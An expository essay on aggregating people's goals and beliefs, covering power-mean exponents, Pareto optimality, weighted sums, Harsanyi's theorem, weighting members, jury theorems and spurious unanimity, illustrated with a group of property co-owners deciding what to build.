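Many formulas count large distances more heavily. A group could, for example, replace each distance d with 2 to the power d and add up the results, but the ranking would then depend on the unit of measurement. Distances of 2 and 2 rank ahead of 0 and 3, because 4 + 4 is less than 1 + 8. If the group halves every weight, the distances become 1 and 1 in the first case and 0 and 1.5 in the second. The second pair now ranks ahead, because 1 + 2.83 is less than 2 + 2. A power mean's ranking doesn't change this way, because halving every distance halves the mean of every outcome.

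*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Cousins showing that only weighted power means satisfy a set of axioms that includes independence of scale. The others include symmetry, which means that swapping two members with equal weight makes no difference, and monotonicity, which means that the group's welfare does not fall when one member's rises. A further assumption, common in this theory, is that members who are equally well off under two outcomes do not affect how those outcomes compare. This assumption leads to adding up some function of each member's number, and independence of scale then requires that function to be a power or a logarithm.

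Which exponent to use depends partly on what the group can measure. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) has a table of the exponents that remain possible under each assumption about comparing people's utilities. The table applies to rules that work for all possible utilities, treat people alike, follow unanimous preferences and compare two outcomes only by the utilities they give.

| What the group can compare between people | What it can use |
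|---|---|
| Nothing | no rule (Arrow's theorem) |
| Sizes of gains and losses, but not levels | the sum |
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | the smallest or the largest utility |
| Both levels and sizes | the sum, the smallest or the largest |
| Ratios, measured from a meaningful zero | any exponent |

An exponent such as 2 therefore requires the most of the distances. The owners must be able to say that member 3 is twice as far from one plan as from another, and that his distance of 4 means the same as anyone else's. Hamming distance allows these comparisons only because the owners have agreed to count every item equally. If they trust their distances only to show who is worst off, they have no basis for squaring them.

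Starting from different axioms, Eguia and Xefteris (2018), in *Social welfare with net utilities*, derive a rule for choosing between two alternatives. It raises each member's gain or loss to a given power, then compares total gains with total losses. Between 1111 and 0010, members 1 and 2 each gain two items from the full plan, member 3 loses three, and member 4 is equally well off either way. With an exponent of 1, the full plan wins 4 to 3. With an exponent of 2, it loses 8 to 9, and the switch comes at about 1.71 instead of 1.27. This version protects the person with the most at stake in the choice, who need not be the person worst served overall.

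### Arguments about the exponent

One practical advantage of the total is that anyone can check it by counting. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) observe that mean income is used everywhere although it ignores inequality, while measures that account for inequality are rare, partly because they are hard to understand without technical training. A group may have trouble defending a result to members who cannot follow the calculation.

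Minimising the total distance also limits how far one extreme member can move the result. Suppose five owners propose yearly garden budgets of €0, €100, €100, €200 and €1,000. The median, €100, minimises the total distance to their proposals. Minimising the sum of squared distances gives the mean, €280, and minimising the largest distance gives the midpoint of the two extremes, €500. If the last owner asks for €2,000 instead, the median stays at €100, but the mean rises to €480 and the midpoint to €1,000. Nehring and Pivato make a similar point about rankings. When members agree about everything except the place of one option, the median rule puts it at its median position, while the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, puts it at roughly its average position. They argue that a democratic procedure should rely as little as possible on any single member's judgment.

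This argument is good when members are expressing judgments that could be mistaken or exaggerated, but weaker when the distances are real burdens. The member at the extreme may then simply be the one who suffers most, and a rule that is insensitive to him leaves out what the group wanted to know.

Another reason to protect the worst-served member is that the group may need his cooperation. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that the full plan works only if member 3 accepts it. He has lost on every item, and if he is angry enough to refuse to pay the extra rent, the owners may not be able to build anything. They recommend an arbitration operator when a decision needs everyone's support. Everaere and colleagues likewise consider the total suitable for combining data from sensors or databases, which cannot object. They consider egalitarian rules important when members may reject a result too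 far from their position.

Leximax carries this much further than most groups would want. If there were a thousand people like members 1 and 2, 0111 would leave each of them one item short and member 3 three short. Leximax would instead choose 0010 or 0100, leaving each of the thousand two items short so that member 3 is only one short. In a very large population someone will always be at an extreme, and leximax gives that person's distance priority over everybody else's. It is better suited to a small group whose members can all leave than to a city.

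Exponents between these extremes take account of how many members are on each side, while making it progressively harder to put the whole loss on one person. Konieczny and Pino Pérez find p = 2 fairly natural because it corresponds to ordinary straight-line distance if each member's distance is drawn on its own axis. That is a modest reason, since the geometry has no bearing on how much a second loss should hurt compared with a first. A group could instead decide how many people should be able to impose the full plan on member 3. In the first table of majorities, an answer of about ten corresponds to an exponent slightly above 2, and an answer of a few hundred to one slightly above 4.

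With an exponent p between 0 and 1, unequal distances score better than equal ones with the same total. For example, when p = ½, distances of 0 and 2 beat distances of 1 and 1. As p approaches 0 from above, the sum of powers approaches the total drastic distance, which gives no credit for a partial match. This can be reasonable when a partial match is almost worthless, but it is a poor choice for most shared goals.

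### Learning the exponent from past choices

If a group cannot agree on an exponent, its past choices may narrow the exponent to a small range. With the distances in the table, if the owners once chose something like 0010 over something like 1111, their exponent was above 1.27. If they also preferred 1111 to 0111, it was below about 1.33.

Pardeshi and colleagues worked out how many observations this takes in general. They assume the decision maker acts as if maximising a power mean of people's utilities, and they estimate the exponent either from the welfare score the decision maker gives each option or from choices between pairs. With pairs, the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if everyone's weight is known. If the weights are unknown too, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. If a random quarter of the recorded choices are wrong,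 the main term in their bound on the number needed is four times as large. They tested their methods on simulated data and on data about a food charity, with utilities for donors, volunteers, dispatchers and the organisations that receive the food.

The method requires knowing how much each option was worth to each person, which groups rarely record. It also recovers the exponent a group has used, whether or not it was fair. If the owners have a history of overruling member 3, using the exponent recovered from their past choices will lead them to do it again.

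### A short menu that covers every exponent

Before choosing an exponent, the owners can also find out which plans could win under at least one. For the original four, the winner at every positive exponent is either the full plan or a single project at the present rent. With ten people like members 1 and 2, the full plan wins below an exponent of about 2.2, the court and car park together win from there to about 5.6, and a single project wins above that. The owners can then debate these three plans, which they understand, instead of the exponent.

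In larger problems an exact menu may be too long, but a short approximate one often exists. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) builds menus of policies for decisions that affect several groups of people. For every exponent from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy on the menu must achieve a chosen share α of the best possible power mean of utilities. The algorithm starts at a very low exponent, finds the best policy there, and searches for a higher exponent up to which that policy is still good enough. It then repeats these steps from the new exponent until it reaches 1.

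The length of the menu is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible reward. It does not depend on how many people or groups the decision affects. In one test, a health programme had to decide which participants to contact on a limited budget. Three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best possible value at every exponent, and they differed visibly in how they treated people of different ages and levels of education.

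A menu based on exponents is usually much shorter than a list of all the outcomes that are Pareto optimal for the members. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) gives an example for a related family, weighted sums. If two people must divide one unit of cost, every possible division is Pareto optimal, but for any weights, at least one of the two divisions in which one person bears the whole cost is a best choice. A short menu leaves out any outcome that the chosen family of rules would never select. Here it omits an equal split, which many people would choose first.

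## Setting weights or looking for Pareto optimal sets

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel left open whether to trade off consistency, compactness, closeness and evidence by weighting them or by looking for a Pareto optimum. A group faces the same choice when it trades off closeness to one member against closeness to another. The mathematics is the same, with each member's distance from the combined set replacing the four criteria, but the two problems may need different answers because members who lose out can complain.

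### Removing dominated outcomes

One outcome *dominates* another if it is better for at least one member and worse for none. For example, a pool alone (1000) puts the co-owners at distances 2, 2, 1 and 2, and a car park alone (0010) puts them at 2, 2, 1 and 1. The car park is better for member 4 and no worse for anyone else, so the owners can rule out building only the pool. Seven of the twelve allowed outcomes are dominated. The other five are Pareto optimal for the members: 1111, 0111, 0010, 0100 and 0000.

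This test doesn't require weights or comparisons between one member's loss and another's gain. But it leaves most of the decision still to be made. Building nothing (0000) passes only because member 3 likes it best. If a member has a single favourite outcome, no other outcome can dominate it, however bad it is for everyone else, so a dictator's choice can also pass.

The test also gets weaker as the group grows. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated random problems with ten yes/no decisions and counted the Pareto optimal solutions. Fewer than 5% of all solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. If m objectives are independent and ties are negligible, the chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1), which is one in eight for four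 objectives and about one in 524,000 for twenty. Real members' views are usually correlated, which makes dominance more common. Members 1 and 2 want the same things, for instance, so adding member 2 doesn't make any more outcomes Pareto optimal. But in a large group with varied views, almost every outcome is likely to be Pareto optimal.

### What weighted sums miss

To choose among the five remaining outcomes, the owners could give each member a positive weight, multiply each member's distance by their weight, and pick the outcome with the lowest sum. That outcome is always Pareto optimal, because any outcome that dominated it would have a lower sum. The weights have to be positive because if member 4's weight were zero, for example, the pool alone would tie with the car park alone.

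Suppose everyone else has a weight of 1. The owners build everything if member 3's weight is below 4/3, a single project if it is between 4/3 and 3, and nothing if it is above 3. They never choose 0111, the court and car park with a higher rent, whatever the other weights are. The distances for 0111 are 1, 1, 3 and 1. The distances for 1111 (0, 0, 4, 1) and 0010 (2, 2, 1, 1) average 1, 1, 2.5 and 1, which is lower for member 3 and the same for the others. So with any positive weights, the weighted sums for 1111 and 0010 average less than the sum for 0111, and at least one of them must be lower than it.

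Each outcome can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each member's distance. Minimising a weighted sum then amounts to moving a straight line (or a plane, with more members) outwards from the zero point until it touches an outcome, and the weights set its slope. Whatever the slope, the line touches some other outcome before one that lies in a dent. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that changing the weights can reach every Pareto optimal point if these points form a curve that bulges towards the zero point, but only the two ends if the curve bulges the other way. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls the points that a weighted sum can find *supported*.

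Other formulas can reach into the dents. The table gives members 1 and 2 a weight of 2 and members 3 and 4 a weight of 1, and the lowest number in each column wins:

| Outcome | Distances | Weighted sum | Weighted sum of squares | Largest weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 0, 0, 4, 1 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| 0111 | 1, 1, 3, 1 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| 0010 or 0100 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| 0000 | 3, 3, 0, 2 | 14 | 40 | 6 |

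Squaring the distances selects 0111, and any exponent above about 1.38 can select it with suitable weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) notes that raising the exponent generally improves the chance of finding all the Pareto optimal solutions.

The last column uses the *weighted Chebyshev* method, which minimises the largest weighted distance. According to *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), this method can produce the whole Pareto set. When all the distances are positive, any Pareto optimal outcome minimises the largest weighted distance if each member's weight is one divided by his distance from that outcome. Its largest weighted distance is then 1, and any other outcome that scores 1 or less must be at least as close to every member. Such an outcome must have the same distances, because otherwise it would dominate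 the Pareto optimal one. If some distances are zero, the same argument works after adding the same positive number to all of them.

Dominated outcomes can tie for first place, as they can with unweighted largest distances. With the weights in the table, 0111, 1011 and 1101 all score 3, and leximax on the weighted distances breaks the tie in favour of 0111.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A weighted sum that cannot select a reasonable compromise looks like a poor tool. The best-known argument for using one anyway is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns groups that can choose lotteries, such as a coin toss between two outcomes. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, gives the conclusion as

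u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where u₀ is the group's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, and the a's and b are constants. The theorem requires the following:

- Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group ranks lotteries the same way, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
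- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The last condition means that the group's utility depends only on the list of members' utilities, since two lotteries with the same list must be equally good for the group. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between his utilities for the two, and the group's expected utility is halfway between its own. The same reasoning applies to any other odds, and a function that preserves all such averages is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group must also prefer whatever makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the weights can all be positive.

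The co-owners' case shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose each member's utility is minus his distance. A coin toss between 1111 and 0010 gives the members expected distances of 1, 1, 2.5 and 1, so it is better than 0111 for member 3 and no worse for the others. A group that respects its members' preferences must then prefer the coin toss to 0111. But if the group follows expected utility, it can prefer the coin toss only if it also prefers at least one of the two results to 0111.

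The weighted sum of squares has to break one of these rules. If the owners average the scores of the two possible results, the coin toss scores 17.5. They then choose 0111, which scores 14, even though the coin toss is better for member 3 and worse for nobody. If they square the expected distances instead, the coin toss scores 11.25, so they prefer it to 0111 but also to both of its possible results.

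This does not prove that the owners should add up plain Hamming distances. Members 1 and 2 may well prefer being one item short for certain to a coin toss between getting everything and missing two items. If squared distances describe how each member feels about such risks, the theorem implies that the group should use a weighted sum of squares. The theorem justifies adding up utilities, but the group still has to find out how distances relate to them.

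A group that breaks the rules only slightly still ends up close to a weighted sum. Nascimento proved that if the group never rates lottery A more than ε below lottery B when no member prefers B to A, the group's utility is within ε/2 of some weighted sum. When the owners average the scores, the squares above miss by at least 3.5 points, so they break the rules by more than a little.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights must be the same in every situation. For example, the group cannot favour member 3 in decisions about rent and member 4 in decisions about parking unless the members' utilities already reflect that difference. The theorem also fails when members use different probabilities, as people with different beliefs normally do.

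Some members may have incomplete preferences. Member 4 has no view on the pool, and the calculations so far have treated him as indifferent, but he may be undecided. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided member by several utility functions. He considers one lottery at least as good as another only if all of them rank it at least as high. The group may be undecided too, and under the usual Pareto principle each of its functions is a weighted sum of members' functions. But this principle lets the group ignore a function that every member considers plausible. Kurata and Nakamura therefore add the rule that if no member considers x at least as good as y, the group must not either. If all the functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the group must then keep a weighted sum for every way of picking one function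 from each member. This respects the members' doubts but makes the group more likely to be undecided.

### Weighted geometric averages

Harsanyi's conclusion is hardest to accept when members share something divisible. If two people divide €100 and each person's utility is the amount they receive, no weighted sum of their utilities is higher for an equal split than for both extremes, as in the earlier example of dividing a cost. Maximizing a weighted geometric average, which raises each utility to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results, instead divides the money in proportion to the weights.

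To do this, it gives up expected utility. If the two people want the same parking space, an equally weighted geometric average of their expected utilities ranks a coin toss above giving the space to either of them. Many people would agree that the coin toss is fairer, which gives them a reason to doubt that a group should follow expected utility.

If utilities are never negative and the set of available utilities is *convex*, then every Pareto optimal outcome with positive utilities is the best one under some weighted geometric average. Convex means that any mixture of two available lists of utilities is also available, which is true if the group can use lotteries. The proof starts from weights under which the outcome maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. Such weights exist because the set is convex. Multiplying each weight by that member's utility from the outcome, then dividing by the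 total so that the results add up to 1, gives the geometric weights.

If similarity is four minus the distance, the coin toss between 1111 and 0010 gives the co-owners expected similarities of 3, 3, 1.5 and 3. In a weighted sum with weights of 1, 1, 4/3 and 1, every lottery between those two outcomes ties for first place, including the coin toss. In a weighted geometric mean with the corresponding weights of 3/11, 3/11, 2/11 and 3/11, the even coin toss is the only winner.

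If the owners refuse to use lotteries, the available set is twelve separate points, and the guarantee no longer holds. Whether a geometric average can select 0111 then depends on where the similarity scale has its zero. Some weights select it if similarity is four or five minus the distance, but none do if similarity is six minus the distance. In that case, member 3's weight would have to be more than 0.449 times the combined weight of members 1 and 2 for 0111 to beat 1111, but less than 0.437 times for it to beat 0010. As the zero point moves further away, the geometric average behaves more like a plain sum, so it too can miss options like 0111 whatever the weights.

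Starting the scale low has a different drawback, because member 3 can again veto the full plan when the scale is four minus the distance. The weighted Chebyshev method is better for a group that cannot use lotteries and wants to be able to reach every Pareto optimal outcome.

### Where the members' weights come from

Weighting everyone equally, the obvious choice, is well defined only after the group chooses a unit for each person's utility, because expected utility leaves that unit arbitrary. Multiplying all of member 3's utilities by ten leaves his preferences the same but gives him ten times the influence on an unweighted sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about Harsanyi's theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales of the utilities are meaningful.

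One remedy is to scale each member's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1 before adding them up. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that a group has to do this if it follows expected utility, respects unanimous preferences, treats members alike and relaxes as little as possible one of two further conditions: that preferences about unavailable options must not matter, and that removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest. A group that relaxes the first condition takes each member's best and worst outcomes from all conceivable options, while one that relaxes the second takes them from the available options.

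A case from Pearce about five kindergarten children shows how the outcomes used to set a scale can change the result. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale is set using only x and y, one extra toy moves each of the four from 0 to 1, as the cure does for the fifth, so x wins by four to one. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the four dies, losing a toy barely lowers their scores, and y wins. Normalised scales can therefore reflect how much something matters to a person, but only if they include outcomes bad enough to make minor losses small by comparison.

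For the co-owners, the normalised losses, scaled over the twelve allowed outcomes, add up to 1 for the full plan, 1.42 for 0111, 1.58 for a single project and 2.5 for building nothing. Normalising slightly disadvantages member 3, because he has a view on four items, which each count for a quarter of his scale, while members 1 and 2 have a view on only three, which each count for a third. The method also treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to everyone, so someone who barely cares about the whole decision gets as much influence as someone whose home depends on it.

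A group could weight members by how strongly they say they feel, but they might exaggerate. It could also weight them by expertise, but this makes more sense for beliefs than for goals, so it is awkward to apply to a set that combines the two. If one owner is an engineer, her opinion about whether the ground can support a pool deserves extra weight, but her wish for a pool does not. A single weight for her whole set would apply to both, so the owners would need separate weights for her beliefs and her goals.

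Weights should at least be consistent between subgroups. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) assumes that if two separate subgroups both consider x at least as good as y, the combined group does too. Under some technical conditions, the only rules that satisfy this give each member a fixed weight and a rank, then take the weighted average of the highest-ranked members present and ignore everyone else. If one subgroup's strict preference must also prevail whenever the other is indifferent, all members have the same rank and only their weights can differ. A group may want different ranks for some factual questions, such as letting a structural survey override the owners' guesses, but then lower-ranked members cannot decide even when the higher-ranked ones are indifferent.

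Members who disagree about the weights could average them, which works better than compromising between the outcomes they lead to. Suppose one faction gives everybody a weight of 1 and arrives at 1111, and another gives member 3 a weight of 4 and arrives at 0000. The allowed outcomes halfway between these, which agree with each on two items, are 0011, 0101 and 1001. All three are dominated, because they raise the rent for a single project. Averaging the weights gives member 3 a weight of 2.5, and the owners then build either the court or the car park at the present rent. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, recommend the same approach for statistical models. A weighted average of Pareto optimal models need not be Pareto optimal, so they average the prior probabilities behind the models and then look for the best model under the averaged prior.

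### Weights in belief merging

Everaere, Fellah and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases*, worked out what weights should do in a merging operator. They interpret a weight as reliability when the group merges beliefs and as power when it merges goals, for instance because some members contribute more than others. They keep the nine postulates for ordinary merging, except that equal treatment now applies only to two members with the same weight. They add four more:

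- If the result already satisfies a member completely, it still does when his weight rises.
- A member's weight does not affect the choice among outcomes that satisfy him completely.
- If there is only one member, his weight makes no difference.
- If the constraint allows an outcome that satisfies a member completely, some weight is large enough to get him his way.

A version of the representation theorem for ordinary merging holds for these operators. The simplest way to build such an operator is to multiply each distance by the member's weight, then add up the results or apply leximax to them. Leximin does not work, because it can leave a member outvoted no matter how large their weight is.

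The fourth postulate makes it important to limit the weights. If the co-owners add weighted distances and the other members each have a weight of 1, member 3 can stop all building with any weight above 3. No weight can get member 4 everything he wants, because the chairman's rule excludes every result that would.

When distances are added, a member with a weight of 3 counts as much as three members with a weight of 1, but this is not true under leximax. In an example from Everaere and colleagues, three members with a weight of 1 want none of three items and one member with a weight of 3 wants all of them. The weighted distances add up to 9 for every outcome, so all outcomes tie. Leximax gives the single member two of the three items, and all three if his weight rises to 4. Everaere and colleagues remark that weights seem to conflict with egalitarian rules, since the rules try to satisfy everyone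 as far as possible and the weights favour some members. A group that chooses leximax to protect its minorities should be wary of combining it with unequal weights.

The result also depends on the formula used to apply the weights. In another of their examples, four doctors disagree about whom to hire, and the hospital's director gives them weights of 1, 4, 5 and 6. Adding the weighted distances favours a candidate who is either mobile or experienced but has no perfect academic record, which is exactly what the second and third doctors want. If the operator instead adds 1 to each distance and raises the result to the power of the doctor's weight before summing, it favours a candidate with a perfect academic record and one of the other two qualities. This formula penalises results that are far from the views of the doctor with the highest weight, who wants all three qualities.

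### Trading off the four criteria

Consistency is the easiest criterion to deal with. Merging operators make it a hard requirement, and a group that has to act on its collective set has good reason to do the same. If the owners instead weighed consistency against closeness, and set the penalty for breaking the chairman's rule at less than 2 units of distance, the forbidden 1110 would beat 1111 and they would have a plan they cannot carry out.

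The other criteria allow more choice. Suppose the owners of a larger estate are writing a charter of shared goals and beliefs, and they have four consistent drafts:

| Draft | Number of statements | Average distance from members |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 6 |
| C | 30 | 2 |
| D | 25 | 7 |

B dominates D because it is both shorter and closer. The other three are Pareto optimal, this time for the criteria rather than the members.

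The owners could fix the weights by deciding how many extra statements one unit of distance is worth. A weighted sum then picks A if that number is below 3⅓ and C if it is above. It never picks B, because the average of A and C, 20 statements at a distance of 5, is better than B. A small change across 3⅓ can therefore triple the length of the charter. Ceyhan also notes that such weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the units and scales of the objectives.

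**A limit on one criterion.** The owners could require at most 20 statements and choose the closest draft that qualifies, which is B. People can usually say how long a document they are willing to read, so a limit is easier to set than an exchange rate between length and closeness. With two criteria, the owners can also get any Pareto optimal draft by choosing the right limit. But a limit can exclude a much closer draft that is only slightly too long. With a limit of 29 statements, the owners would still get B, although C has only 30 statements and is three times as close.

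The owners could give the criteria a **strict priority** order, using each one only to break ties on those above it. This works if closeness comes before compactness, because the shorter of two equally close sets wins. If compactness came first, the empty set would always win, and closeness would never be considered. Putting evidence first would go against Goertzel's wish that factual correctness should not always override people's preferences.

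The owners could also look at A, B and C and pick one. This suits a short list, but with four criteria and thousands of candidates, the list may be far too long to read. It also includes useless options, such as the empty set, which is Pareto optimal for the same reason that it ranks first when compactness comes first. Looking for a Pareto optimum therefore does not by itself rule out an empty charter.

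*Interactive methods* show people a few candidates at a time and use their reactions to find the next ones. In some of these methods, people set a target for each criterion and the computer looks for the Pareto optimal candidate closest to meeting them all. If the owners aim for 15 statements and a distance of 4, and count 10 statements or 2 units of distance as one step, the largest shortfall is 2 steps for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, so they would see B first. They still need an exchange rate, but they can change the targets after seeing the result. In another method, NIMBUS, people look at a candidate and say which criteria should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse.

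Ceyhan's ParetoChat uses a language model to translate ordinary requests into settings for methods like these, while a separate program does the optimisation. In simulations, a second language model played the decision maker and a hidden formula scored the results. ParetoChat needed fewer solutions than established interactive methods, but their quality was less consistent. When Ceyhan applied it to past data on assigning couriers to food orders, it also sometimes translated requests incorrectly, so users of such a tool should be able to see and correct its settings. ParetoChat serves one decision maker at a time, so owners who want different charters would also need a way to decide which request to make next.

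## Combining beliefs about facts with goals

A rule that merges goals with beliefs can lead a group to believe whatever would let it have what it wants. Suppose a block with 100 owners is considering a swimming pool, which needs firm ground. Sixty owners think the ground is soft, but 70 want a pool, so at least 30 want one even though they think the ground is soft. If the owners choose the option with the smallest total Hamming distance from their views, "firm ground and a pool" scores 90, since it goes against 60 owners on the ground and 30 on the pool. "Soft ground and no pool" scores 110. The owners would therefore conclude that the ground is firm, although most of them think it is soft and nobody has tested the soil.

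The usual postulates for merging operators allow this because, as Everaere and colleagues observe, they don't distinguish goals from beliefs. But a soil test could show that 60 owners are wrong about the ground, whereas no test could prove 70 owners wrong for wanting a pool.

### Finding the truth and representing the group

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, distinguish two purposes of merging. The *epistemic view* is that merging should get as close as possible to the true state of the world. The *synthesis view* is that it should represent what the members hold, right or wrong. Beliefs can be merged for either purpose, but goals only for the second, because there is no true goal for the group to discover. For example, a panel of economists wants its GDP forecast to be correct, but a report on what a town thinks about vaccines should include the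 town's mistakes.

*Jury theorems* explain why majority rules are suited to finding the truth. The oldest, which Condorcet published in 1785, applies when members independently judge a question with two possible answers and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three members, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

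This argument does not carry over to goals. If an owner disagrees with a large majority about the ground, he is probably mistaken, and the group loses little by ignoring him. But if he is outvoted on the rent, he still has to pay it, and the vote has not corrected any error. The group therefore has reason to consider how much he loses and whether others could share the loss, which egalitarian rules such as leximax take into account. Everaere and colleagues also see a use for egalitarian rules with beliefs under the synthesis view, because these rules give a more consensual picture of what the group thinks.

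Condorcet's theorem is weakest in its assumption that people judge independently. If all the owners rely on one surveyor who is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time, however many owners there are. In *Social Epistemology*, Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the conclusion that huge groups are infallible to inappropriate premises. More defensible premises still imply that groups do better than individuals, but not that they are always right.

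Everaere and colleagues extended the theorem to members who leave several possibilities open. They call a member reliable if she is more likely to leave the truth open than any particular falsehood. In a large group of independent, equally reliable members, the possibility that the most members leave open is almost certainly the true one. Adding up drastic distances selects this possibility. In simulations with 1,024 possibilities, where each member included the truth with probability 0.7 and each falsehood with probability 0.4, fewer than 50 members were enough to find the truth more than 90% of the time. With 128 possibilities and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, members could barely tell truth from falsehood, and it took 800 of them.

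Adding up Hamming distances can fail this test. Suppose the ground is firm and the drains are sound. Of the 100 owners, 40 get both right, 30 think that only the drains are sound, and 30 think that neither is true. The truth is the most common answer, and it has the smallest total drastic distance, 60 against 70 for either mistaken answer. But because 60 owners think the ground is soft, "soft ground and sound drains" has the smallest total Hamming distance, 70 against 90 for the truth. A larger group with the same tendencies would make this mistake more reliably. Leximax with Hamming distance also fails the test.

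The best rule depends on how people go wrong, so the example is not a general argument for drastic distance. In *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis look for the state of the world that would make the members' answers most probable. Adding up Hamming distances finds this state if each additional item a possibility gets wrong makes it less likely, by the same factor, to appear in a member's set. The owners in the example do not err this way, since as many of them are wrong about both items as about the ground alone. Adding up drastic distances is best if members misjudge every possibility with the same probability, below one half. Leximax can also be best, but only if large mistakes are so rare that one distant member is strong evidence against an outcome, which is likely to be true of few groups.

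They also proved that any rule of this kind must satisfy seven of the nine merging postulates if members err independently. The two exceptions require the group to keep everything its members hold when nothing conflicts, and to treat two members' sets equally. The first exception makes sense for a group that wants the truth, because its members may all be wrong.

### How far to follow the evidence

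Condorcet's theorem treats the members' opinions as the only evidence. The owners may also have a soil test that supports a belief hardly any of them hold. Goertzel's fourth criterion, the amount of evidence for the beliefs in the collective set, is meant for such cases.

Roko Mijic suggested that a superintelligence should find the correct answer to any factual question and change the preferences that rest on false beliefs. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel responds that he wants only a bias toward fact. He objects that people's reactions to a correct answer are hard to predict, partly because each person's reaction depends on everyone else's.

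To apply such a bias, the group could credit the belief that the evidence favours with half the base-10 logarithm of the odds for it, and subtract this credit from the belief's average distance to the members. The logarithm lets independent pieces of evidence add up. If 80 of the 100 owners think the ground is firm, accepting "firm" puts the collective set at an average distance of 0.2 from them on this item, and accepting "soft" puts it at 0.8. A soil test that makes soft ground ten times as likely as firm ground earns "soft" a credit of 0.5, which is less than the gap of 0.6, so the group still accepts "firm". The same test would outweigh any majority smaller than 75 to 25. With odds of more than 100 to 1, the evidence would outweigh even a unanimous group. The owners could prevent that by capping the credit just below 1, but then no amount of evidence could overturn a false belief that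 they all share.

Goertzel gives no formula, but he suggests that the group could choose a measure of evidence that is compact and close, on average, to the measures its members favour. This would make the criterion much less useful for correcting the group's beliefs, because a group that trusts rumours would adopt a measure that counts rumours as good evidence.

When a group changes a belief, its members may keep or drop the goals that depended on it. If the test shows soft ground, some of the 70 owners who want a pool will give it up, and others would rather pay for deeper foundations. The group can find out by asking each owner what they would want in either case. People may misjudge their own reactions, but their answers are a better guide than someone else's guess. Asking them also lets the group follow the evidence on the facts without deciding for its members what they should then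 want.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can also want the same action because they disagree about the facts. Suppose A and B can make a bet in which B pays A 1 if some event happens and A pays B 1 if it does not. Taking part costs each of them 0.1, so together they lose 0.2 whatever happens. A gives the event a probability of 0.9 and so expects 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. B gives it a probability of 0.1 and also expects 0.7, so both want to take part. At the average of their probabilities, 0.5, each would expect −0.1. No shared probability would make the bet attractive to both, since A needs one above 0.55 and B needs one below 0.45.

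Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. It can be harder to spot than in a bet. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, describes a choice between options x and y. Alice expects 4.4 from x and 5.0 from y, and Bob expects 4.1 from x and 6.9 from y, so both prefer y. But there are two possible states of the world, and x gives the pair a total utility of 12 in either state, while y gives them 10 in one and 8 in the other. Each prefers y because each thinks the state that favours them is more likely. If they average their probabilities and their utilities, x has the higher expected utility.

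The *Pareto principle* requires a group to go along with its members whenever they all agree on how two options compare. Averaging violates it in both examples, and other methods do no better. The trouble arises from four conditions:

- Each member ranks options by expected utility, using his own probabilities.
- The group also ranks options by expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one utility function.
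- If every member considers one option at least as good as another, so does the group.
- For each member, there are two outcomes that he ranks differently and between which everyone else is indifferent.

When everyone has the same probabilities, these conditions lead to the weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. When probabilities differ, the group can give weight only to members who share its own probabilities, so if no two members have the same probabilities, one person's preferences become the group's. Hylland and Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, for rules that combine probabilities and utilities separately, and Mongin proved another in 1995. Metschl's version distinguishes two kinds of dictator. One person determines the group's utilities if no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', and one person determines its probabilities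 if no member's utilities are a mixture of the others'.

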